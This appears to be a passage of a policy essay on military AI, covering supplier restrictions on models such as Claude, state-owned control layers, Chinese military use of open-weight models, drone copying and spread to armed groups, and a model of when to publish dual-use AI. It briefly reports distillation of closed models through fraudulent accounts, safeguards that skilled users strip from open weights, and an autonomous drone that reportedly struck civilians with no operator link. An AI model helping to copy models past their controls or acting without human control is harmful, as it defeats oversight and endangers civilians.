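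The case against supplier restrictions is that nobody elected the supplier. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a kind of weapon, but neither voters nor the soldiers who depend on a model can remove the company's chief executive. This objection applies even for people who agree with Anthropic's two bans, because the same principle would protect a supplier with other politics that refused to help defend a particular ally. SpaceX's attempt to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink shows that a supplier's restrictions can affect a war.

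The problem is worse when decisions are urgent. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. About a month before Michael's declaration, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a company that can grant exceptions has a say in operations, even if it rarely uses it.

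Both cases get weaker as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable supplier has an independent 70 percent chance of refusing some use. With eight suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is under 6 percent. Real companies watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but an army needs only one to agree. If a good open-weight model is also available, the chance of being refused falls to nearly zero, because the army can use the model without a supplier's permission.

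An army with several suppliers thus has little to fear if one of them refuses to allow a particular use of its AI. For the same reason, the public can't count on suppliers to stop a government from misusing AI. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon needed about half a year of migration work and, if Michael is right, lost no capability that its users miss.

### Layers that the state owns

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should treat commercial models as interchangeable parts of a system whose rules it owns. They say a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders by building refusals into a model, changing it in an update, threatening to withdraw it, or keeping the reasons for the model's behaviour secret. Staff may also slowly adapt their work to whatever the model does easily, without any decision by the supplier.

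In their design, a request to rank possible targets would pass through six layers:

1. An input layer records where the data came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more replaceable models produce the ranking, in a standard format.
3. A layer the state controls decides which model gets the task, and sends it to another if the first refuses or is unavailable.
4. A further layer applies the state's own limits, such as a rule that any strike near a hospital needs extra review.
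5. An authorised person approves or rejects the recommendation. The model's output cannot trigger an attack by itself.
6. The system logs the model, its version, the prompt and the human decision, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The second layer could hold either closed or open-weight models. The most capable models tend to be closed, so an army that insisted on owning its weights would often have to settle for a weaker one. Swapping models is harder than it looks in the diagram, because a second model will make different mistakes and staff have to learn them. The months that the Pentagon spent replacing Claude give some idea of how long a swap can take when nobody has designed the system for it.

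Wei and Shu built no system and ran no experiments, so it is unclear how well their design would work under the pressure of war. The design also transfers all the power it takes from the supplier to the state. If Claude had refused a task, the third layer would have sent it to a more willing model. Whether anyone then stopped the task would depend on rules the state had written for itself in the fourth layer. The design protects operational control, and it gives the public a good record of abuses if somebody outside the armed forces can read the logs.

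### What China has done with published models

Publishing a model's weights removes supplier restrictions for everyone, including the publisher's rivals. The best-documented case involves Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for commanders making operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised, and within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies.

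ChatBIT was a research project, and there is little sign that Chinese units relied on it. Llama's licence did not prevent it, but the model may have given China little that it could not soon have got elsewhere. By 2025 the Chinese army had strong domestic models to choose from. Reuters found about a dozen of its procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The state arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a planning system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These are the developers' own claims, and the speed of the assessments does not show whether they were good.

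Of these cases, only ChatBIT shows a publisher losing control of a model to a rival army. The Chinese state could presumably have obtained DeepSeek's models for military use even if the company had kept them closed.

American legislators are now worried about American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on the practice. It examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

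The chairs compared this with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the model may still behave as its original developer trained it to. So a developer that can no longer switch off its model may still influence what it does for people who don't know where it came from.

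The same report deals with military uses more directly in an annex, "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", about a Chinese AI company and the Chinese army's cyber branch. An American AI developer had found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Keeping an American model closed delayed public access to comparable cyberattack capabilities by only a few months.

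The House Homeland Security Committee also describes how developers can copy a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and used those answers to reproduce the models' abilities. The chairs want tougher American policy and chose evidence that supports it, but if they are right, China has had a substitute for some of what American companies declined to publish.

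China encourages its companies to publish their models for reasons of rivalry. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about making foreign users depend on Chinese technology. Neither Ukraine nor the cases from earlier wars offered an example of a state encouraging publication for such reasons. However, China's motive is market share and influence abroad, rather than getting weapons to the front quickly.

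Trump administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that American open models had become more important because Chinese companies hoped to sell theirs abroad, and the House chairs recommended building one. Each country therefore has a reason to publish open models because the other does, and anything that Nvidia releases to compete with DeepSeek is as available to the Chinese army as Llama was. This incentive may not last, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That fits Habibi's finding that companies publish their models when they are behind and close them once they are well ahead.

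### Language models and drone guidance

This dispute is almost entirely about language models, not the software that steers a drone into a tank. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, according to Grogan. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 67,000 times as much as a 10-megabyte recognition model for a small drone. An army runs V3 in a data centre and uses it for reports, plans and code. Smaller language models fit on a laptop or in a vehicle like Norinco's, but a $448 drone doesn't have a computer that can run one and has little use for one.

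Supplier restrictions on drone vision were weak long before 2026. Ukrainian developers mostly build on published algorithms, which they can use without any company's permission. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used object detector YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research, partly because of its military applications, but other people kept developing YOLO.

Language models can still affect who is killed, so it is worth arguing about who sets their limits. If a model reads intelligence reports and suggests which buildings to strike, its errors may reach a commander in a neat list that looks more certain than it should. But a ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, even if Anthropic could enforce it perfectly, would not stop an army from fitting a small published vision model to a drone and letting it choose targets.

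## How shared capabilities reach rivals and armed groups, and what slows them

An army or armed group can get a capability that somebody else developed in five ways. It can download published software, capture a weapon and copy it, receive one from a friendly state, buy restricted parts from a reseller, or learn from people who gained experience in another war. Some of these routes begin with a government's decision to share, but others would stay open even if every government kept its secrets.

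### From the Shahed to LUCAS

The best-documented case of copying starts with the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes on impact. Iran exported it to Russia, which now builds its own version, the Geran-2, in large numbers and has used it heavily against Ukraine. Ukraine collected the wrecks, and during the Biden administration a small Pentagon team took one and worked out how to build it, according to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Former officials said the American military had last copied a foreign design for its own use about half a century earlier, when it reproduced a Soviet pontoon bridge.

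The American copy is called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). SpektreWorks, a small firm in Arizona, first showed it publicly in July 2025. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks it is probably an armed version of a target drone the firm already made to imitate the Shahed for air-defence training.

LUCAS is smaller than the original Shahed. According to The Aviationist (2026), it has a range of 350 nautical miles and a 40-pound payload, compared with 1,350 nautical miles and a 110-pound warhead for the Shahed, and costs about $35,000. The US government owns the design, so it can give the drawings to any factory. Colonel Nicholas Law, who directs experimentation for the Pentagon's research office, said LUCAS was "designed to go to multiple manufacturers" (Schauer, 2025, *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*). The Pentagon has picked five,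 which will together build about 1,500 drones a month if each reaches the planned rate of about 300.

American forces first used the LUCAS attack drone in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). In March, people in Iraq recovered one that had crashed almost undamaged. Iran says it shot down another in July and one more over the port of Bandar Abbas in October. The United States had not confirmed the October loss when DeCamp reported it in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026). *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sat 18th July 2026* (METIS, 2026) reports that Iranian fishermen recovered a LUCAS from the Strait of Hormuz, which may be the drone Iran says it shot down in July. This report comes from an event log that does not verify its sources.

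Iran's decision to share the Shahed with Russia probably hastened the American copy, LUCAS, because it left many wrecks in Ukraine to study. But American experts had been collecting pieces of Iranian attack drones since at least 2021, when one hit the tanker Mercer Street and killed two people aboard, as Janes (2021) reported. American engineers could have designed a cheap propeller drone decades ago, but the United States had been spending "zero dollars" on such systems, according to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped lead the LUCAS project as a Pentagon official. The Pentagon mainly learned from the war in Ukraine that such drones were worth buying, and Iran could not have kept that secret.

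The plan to use five manufacturers has even less to do with the wreck in Iraq, because the number of factories building LUCAS drones did not affect where that one came down.

### What a wreck gives away

An engineer with an intact LUCAS can learn enough to start building the airframe by measuring the wings, taking the engine apart and cutting through the skin to see its layers. Iran gains little from this, since it already makes a larger version with almost four times the range.

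The radio equipment is less useful to a captor. OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, has a picture of a LUCAS with what appears to be a Starlink antenna, and its analysts say several drones can exchange messages in flight. According to Militarnyi's *US Plans to Mass-Produce LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Used in Strikes on Iran*, the satellite link carries live video and lets operators change the target during flight. A captor may be unable to use that link because the satellite operator can refuse to connect a lost terminal.

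To copy the software, the engineer has to read the memory chips. If the maker encrypted their contents and stored the key in a tamper-resistant chip, the data is useless. The engineer may still be able to switch the computer on, show it pictures and record how it reacts, which can reveal weaknesses without the code. Even a complete copy would become outdated without the developer's training footage, simulators and test results.

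Armed forces can also decide in advance what they are willing to lose. After Iran captured a malfunctioning American underwater drone in September 2026, the US military said the drone was an older model that collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*.

That precaution becomes harder to take as drones become more autonomous. In May 2026, two months after the crash in Iraq, the American company Shield AI announced that it would put its Hivemind software on LUCAS. Hivemind changes routes in flight, avoids obstacles and coordinates groups of drones. Shield AI planned an autumn demonstration in which one operator would command a swarm, and it said humans would keep control of strike decisions. To keep working after its radio links fail, a swarm must carry this software on board.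 An autonomous drone resists jamming better than one that depends on a satellite link, but it has more on board worth stealing, because every flight takes some of its maker's best software into enemy territory.

Hivemind has also flown on much more expensive aircraft, including Anduril's drone wingman for the Air Force. A flaw that Iranian engineers found in a $35,000 drone might help them against a combat jet, depending on how much code the two versions of Hivemind share.

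### An American computer in a Russian drone

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) described a Russian drone that finds, classifies and selects targets without an operator's approval. It carries a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres and navigates visually by the terrain. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) similarly describes a drone called the V2U, which is probably the same one. If these accounts are right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon by SIPRI's definition.

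The V2U's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, an American module for running vision models in robots and cameras. It sits on a Chinese carrier board, which connects it to power and other parts. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that Russia gets Jetson hardware through grey-market supply chains, meaning resellers outside the maker's control. Nvidia sells the modules for civilian products, and they are small enough to post from one country to another, so Russia got them without any military sharing.

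Neither the Institute for the Study of War nor IEP identifies the recognition model that runs on the chip. Russian developers could have started from the same published algorithms as the Ukrainians, and their own drones film Ukrainian vehicles every day. The drone also has a drive of more than 100 gigabytes. A recognition model for a small drone might need a ten-thousandth of that, so the drive presumably stores terrain images or recorded video.

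It is unclear how well the software works. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly broke off a mission, circled, and attacked a column of vehicles and civilians. IEP treats this as coordination among the drones, but a fault could have produced similar behaviour. In January 2024 another Russian drone, the Lancet-3, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. IEP reports that the V2U has no link to an operator once it is in the air, so nobody could have called off the attack on the column. Russia chose to give up operational control of the V2U, and did not need a shared design to do so.

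### Sponsors, trainers and online videos

Iran supplied the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, with the type of drone that hit the Mercer Street. The same type had already been used in attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2019. Sharing caused the spread in this case, since the Houthis probably could not have developed such long-range drones alone then. Iran shared selectively, with an enemy of its enemy, as Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance would predict. The Houthis have since passed on some of what they know. According to ADF, a US Africa Command magazine, they are working with two Somali groups, al-Shabaab and Islamic State Somalia, which still use drones mostly for reconnaissance.

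Rival sponsors can also arm both sides of a war. In Sudan, the army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the opposing Rapid Support Forces (RSF) get supplies through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025.

Trained people can spread a capability without carrying any drawings or code. Goxho (2026) writes that Ukrainian specialists are training the FLA, a rebel movement in northern Mali, to fight Russian forces with fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a long, thin cable that jammers cannot affect. If so, the war with Russia has led Ukraine to teach a technique to an armed group in a third country. The FLA has also joined JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the region, in an assault on targets across Mali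 in which both groups used armed drones. JNIM was flying armed drones before that assault and had little need for Ukrainian training in the basics, but it could learn the fibre-optic technique from the FLA.

Other groups have built their drone capabilities mainly from public knowledge and ordinary parts, without needing an army to share anything. Resistance groups in Myanmar took up drones after the 2021 military coup and have carried out more than 2,100 strikes, according to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread to commercial components, open-source knowledge, improvised workshops and networks in which groups teach one another. One such group, Shar Htoo Waw, trains drone units and supplies them with materials.

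Armed groups have still learned a good deal from the war in Ukraine. In ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), the terrorism researcher Don Rassler calls the drone work of African extremists "mostly homegrown" and says they can study the war on YouTube or Instagram. Soldiers post combat videos to raise morale and money, and few people think of this as technology transfer. But the videos may be more useful than a leaked technical drawing to a group that wants to learn how to fly an FPV drone into a truck.

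### What the counts include

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (December 2025) counted 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time that year. ACLED logs reports of political violence worldwide, and its count includes insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. IEP counted 565 armed groups using ACLED's data, but its figure covers eight years and may include state forces.

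A group needs only one attack to appear on these lists, so Islamic State West Africa Province, with ten recorded drone attacks since 2014, counts the same as JNIM, which has used drones in more than 100 cases in three years. Both figures come from The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

Counts of drone attacks vary widely by source. For Colombia in 2025, ACLED recorded 149 and the defence ministry 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Both had found almost none two years earlier, so the rise is real even if its size is uncertain. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 percent of non-state attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. If Myanmar's 2,100 strikes fell within the remaining tenth, groups in that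 region would have had to carry out about 19,000, so the sources are probably counting different things.

None of these totals separates autonomous attacks from remotely piloted ones, so the number of groups that have used autonomy is unknown, though probably very small. The usual example is still the Kargu drones in Libya in 2020, and analysts dispute whether those chose their own targets. The Shahed-type drones that Iran gives its partners need no pilot, but the basic versions fly to coordinates entered before launch.

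Drones don't have to be advanced to kill many people. By IEP's count, Ukraine accounts for almost half of the world's recorded drone strikes since 2018 but only 16.5 percent of the deaths. Sudan, Myanmar and Syria, where the drones are mostly less advanced, account for another 30 percent of the deaths.

### Why access may not be enough

The main objection to this argument is that groups or people who obtain a weapon or its design, such as a militia with a drone or a general with a stolen blueprint, may be unable to do much with it.

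Long before he worked on LUCAS, Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money depends partly on the price of each weapon and whether civilian industry already makes the parts. The organisational change is how far an armed force has to alter its training, its career paths and its idea of its purpose. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, but it forces an established group to change how it recruits and fights. Young groups adopted it readily, while older ones such as the IRA and ETA did not.

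In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons have become harder to copy because they now contain so many interacting parts that serious problems appear only when engineers assemble and test them. The teams that solve these problems learn through experience, and little of what they learn is written in documents a spy could steal. Before the First World War, Germany could match new British battleships within a few years because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. China has spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage.

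In 2016 the same two scholars applied this reasoning to drones, including loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were exaggerated, since even rich countries had struggled with such weapons. That conclusion now looks wrong for cheap one-way drones. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, got LUCAS from a $30 million contract into combat in less than a year. The underlying theory that complexity makes copying hard holds up better, since a Shahed is a simple aircraft with a small petrol engine.

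### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment shows how hard it can be for even the American armed forces, the richest in the world, to adopt autonomous drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorted the obstacles into eight kinds. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of whether each would also hold back a militia.

| Bottleneck | Example from the US military | Would it slow a militia? |
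|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions | Yes |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone until 2025, though units had begun leaving it behind | Less, if the group is young |
| Bureaucracy | A programme that promised thousands of drones within two years delivered hundreds | Hardly |
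| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older drone | Hardly |
| Industry | Rules against Chinese parts make American drones far more expensive | Only if it needs many drones |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter took six years to get from first flight to clearance for operations | No |
| Integration | A captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Somewhat |
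| Oversight | Some pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | No |

Several of these obstacles are rules that states impose on themselves, sometimes for good reason. Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight but keep them, because they protect soldiers and civilians. A militia that skips both can field a drone within a week, though it may be a bad one. Limited adoption capacity may therefore hold back careful armies more than reckless groups.

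War also lowers many of the barriers for states. Ukraine has cut the approval time for new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of the eight bottlenecks, though not the shortage of factories or the difficulty of reorganising an army. A wartime emergency therefore makes a government more willing to share capabilities, and makes both its own forces and its enemy's quicker to use the ones they get.

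Despite the urgency of the war, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One Ukrainian manufacturer called automatic guidance "raw" after almost two years of testing. The cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, and the software had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic cable, an old technology that defeated jamming without AI. An expert warned that Ukraine's AI, which relies on commercial and open-source technology, was reaching "glass ceilings". If that is right, a country that builds on what others have published will eventually need large investments of its own to make further progress.

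That picture is now partly out of date, because Ukrainian firms began mass-producing drones with automatic guidance a few months later. By August 2026, Steckler considered their scale and low price the biggest change. Carnegie's price of $300 for a guidance module is higher than the one CSIS gave, but an army can easily afford either.

Choosing targets and flying in swarms have advanced much less. The head of the module maker The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that software cannot yet replace them. Steckler writes that all uncrewed systems still need at least one human pilot. Accounts of the V2U contradict this, but Russia launches only a few dozen of them a day, while Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones a day.

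Autonomous flight may be getting easier to adopt for firms that can buy the software. Shield AI says its Hivemind software helped Honeywell achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54, according to *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026). That figure comes from the seller and describes an experienced aerospace company, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a militia could do the same.

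### Whether cheap drones escape the theory

Horowitz and the Gillis based their theories largely on carriers, fighters and other expensive systems. People worried about sharing can argue that cheap drones require so little money and organisation that neither theory is very reassuring.

Cost is a weak barrier to armed groups that want drones. A confidential UN estimate, cited by IEP, put the RSF's gold production in 2024 at 10 tonnes, worth about $860 million. A tenth of that would buy roughly 190,000 drones at the price of a Vyriy-10. Few armed groups have gold mines, but even poor groups can afford ten drones.

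The organisational demands of using drones are also falling. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, whereas automatic guidance takes a day or less to learn. Building drones may also come to require less skill. Altman (2026) reported in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* that the robotics company Machina won a $9 million contract in November 2026 to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites. The Gillis' argument relies on knowledge that exists only in the experience of workers and engineers. If a robot can build the drone from a file, some of that knowledge is in the file, and a thief can copy it. Machina still has to show that this works, and a thief would also need the robots.

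But money and organisation still affect who uses drones well. *On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that the groups that pioneered drones, such as Hezbollah and Hamas, had state support, which gave them more resources and expertise than other groups. In Myanmar, the resistance had the same public knowledge as before, but it began to lose its lead once the army, which had more money, took drones seriously. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) attributes the loss to jammers and trouble getting parts.

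How much adoption capacity limits an armed group depends on what the group is trying to do. It is now a weak barrier to a single attack on an airport or a crowd, because most of what the group needs is in shops and on the internet. A long campaign against an army that uses jamming takes steady supplies, trained crews and constant changes in method, so the older theories about adoption capacity still hold there. Terminal guidance could weaken that barrier too. Myanmar's rebels already have drone designs and pilots, so a cheap guidance module that jammers cannot stop would help them more than another airframe.

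## Whether withholding a capability delays enemies or allies

The strongest case for sharing is that a government that withholds a capability may delay its allies for longer than its enemies. Secrecy delays only people who have no substitute, and an enemy state often has more ways of finding one than an ally does. An enemy can send spies, collect wrecked equipment and ignore licences. An ally does not normally steal from its partner, so it has to wait for permission or develop its own version. Russia, for example, gets American Jetson computers from grey-market resellers, while Ukrainian companies had to wait for export permits and visas to take part in the Pentagon's drone contest.

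Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned this argument into a mathematical model of when a laboratory should publish the weights of a dual-use AI system, which helps both attackers and defenders. Commey's examples come mostly from cybersecurity, so applying the model to weapons in a war is only an illustration.

### How long each side waits

Suppose a laboratory keeps a model to itself. Everyone else then has an acquisition rate, written λ, which measures how quickly they tend to get an adequate substitute by any route. At a rate of 0.95 a year, someone who still lacks a substitute has a chance of about 0.95 ÷ 365, or 0.26 percent, of getting one on any given day. Commey keeps the rate constant, so a long search without success brings success no closer. The waiting time *T* then follows an exponential distribution:

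**P(*T* > *t*) = e^(−λ*t*)**

In words, the chance of still lacking a substitute shrinks by the same proportion every year. The average wait is 1/λ years.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, have a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders have a rate of 0.70. Opportunists, such as small criminal groups, have hardly any other route, so their rate is close to zero. In a war, the enemy can also recover weapons from the battlefield. Suppose, for illustration, that this route has a rate of 1.0 a year. The rates of independent routes add up, so the enemy's total rises from 0.95 to 1.95.

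| Who is waiting | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of still lacking it after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversary | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | Near 0 | Indefinite | Near 1 |
| Adversary that also captures weapons | 1.95 | 0.51 years | 0.14 |

Publication would give the model to everyone at once. Under secrecy, the chance that someone has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and at every date this is larger for whoever has the higher rate. Secrecy therefore gives the adversary more expected time with the capability than the defenders exactly when

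**λ(adversary) > λ(defenders)**

Commey also values early access more than late access, which does not change the condition. With a discount rate ρ, someone who has to find a substitute gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the value of having the model from the start. At Commey's ρ of 0.35, that share is 73 percent for adversaries and 67 percent for defenders. The adversaries' advantage is small and holds only on average, since defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 percent of the time, though only 26 percent with the capture route.

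The last column of the table also shows how much publication adds, because publication helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting. After a year it adds 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for the adversary, or 0.14 if the adversary has been capturing weapons. When the adversary can capture weapons, secrecy therefore hinders the defenders much more than the adversary.

Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey chose them for illustration. The capture route matters only if a wreck gives the enemy a working substitute, which a module with well-encrypted software may not. Commey also treats each side's search as independent, but when a company such as DeepSeek publishes a strong model, enemies and allies get a substitute on the same day. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the leading open-weight models did about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four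 to seven months earlier. If everyone can download a substitute that soon, withholding a model makes less difference to either side.

### What an enemy's head start leaves out

A faster enemy is a reason to share, but publication may still be the worse choice because it also reaches opportunists. Suppose the capability is equally useful to everyone, and an adversary does as much harm with it as a defender prevents. After a year, publication adds 0.50 on the defenders' side and 0.39 on the adversary's, a margin of 0.11. It also gives opportunists almost the full capability, so publication is better only if they do less than about 11 percent as much harm with it as defenders prevent. With the capture route, this limit rises to about 35 percent. War makes publication easier to justify in this example, but a moderately dangerous group of opportunists would still make it the worse choice.

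Irreversibility reduces the margin further, so Commey charges publication a one-off cost for losses that persist.

The adversary may also get more use out of the same capability than defenders do. At the baseline rates, publication adds more to the adversary than to defenders after one year if the adversary can get over 28 percent more use out of it. An army with thousands of trained drone crews might easily gain that much more from a guidance program than an ally that is still setting up its first drone unit.

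The adversary's rate can also be lower than the defenders'. In Commey's example, the adversary's rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, and after a year publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defenders. This could describe a poor, isolated enemy facing a group of rich industrial countries.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies:

- *Controlled access.* The laboratory runs the model or approves its users, and can cut them off.
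- *A defender-first window.* Chosen defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets it after a set time.
- *Safeguarded open weights.* The laboratory publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- *Minimally restricted open weights.* The laboratory publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

In the model's baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performed best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access was clearly worse, and minimally restricted weights were worst. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because windows in the model were capped at two years and the result was close to that limit.

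Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These shares do not measure how likely each policy is to be best in reality. Narrowing the range of every input lowered the share for controlled access to 7.7 percent, and widening the ranges raised it to 32.3 percent.

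In the simulations, whether controlled access was the best choice depended more on the number of opportunists and the harm they do than on how quickly a sophisticated enemy finds a substitute. Controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 percent of those with the fastest, a decline consistent with the case for sharing. The difference was larger for opportunistic misuse: controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most.

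A defender-first window protects only if the chosen defenders start using the model before the adversary gets a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average to do so, and a 1.72-year window succeeds 72 percent of the time. The success rate falls to 56 percent if the adversary also captures weapons at the invented rate.

A government at war can also share a capability with chosen allies without publishing it. Those allies get it immediately, and the enemy gains only more places to steal it from. With the 5 percent yearly theft risk assumed earlier for each firm, copies at twelve allied firms would lower the enemy's chance of still lacking the capability after a year from 0.39 to 0.21. One extra copy on a protected platform would lower it only to 0.37. Opportunists would get nothing unless the material leaked further. The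 claim that secrecy mainly delays allies therefore supports selective sharing much more strongly than it supports publication.

### What defenders can do with the knowledge

Defenders also need to be able to turn what they learn into protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared fields in which researchers publish dangerous findings. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Publishing a better centrifuge design for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build bunkers to survive them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

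They expected publication to most help people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state with good engineers may be above this zone, and a gang that cannot train a model is below it. The format also matters, because less skilled people can use finished code or weights even when a research paper would not help them.

Commey lists a foreign competitor's release as one way to get a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. This makes sense for laboratories that could agree on a rule, but it is less useful to a government whose rival's companies will publish no matter what that government decides.

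Shevlane and Dafoe gave drones as an example of a threat with no cheap, effective defence, since a drone can approach an airport or oil plant from many directions. That has changed since 2020. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian air attacks rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, despite record attacks. The share getting through roughly halved, so Russia would have had to launch about twice as many weapons to get the same number through.

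Wider access also increases the number of weapons and tools on both sides, which can change who benefits. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that growth in both sides' efforts may favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a drone's control software has ten flaws, and its maker and an enemy each search for them at random. If each finds two, the enemy will on average know of 1.6 flaws that the maker has missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls to 0.9, because the maker has repaired all but one.

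This pattern appears when a defender can eventually cover every weak point and a fully covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting, doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that drones are different, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they note that such forecasts have a poor record. Most analysts before the First World War did not foresee how much machine guns and barbed wire would favour the defence.

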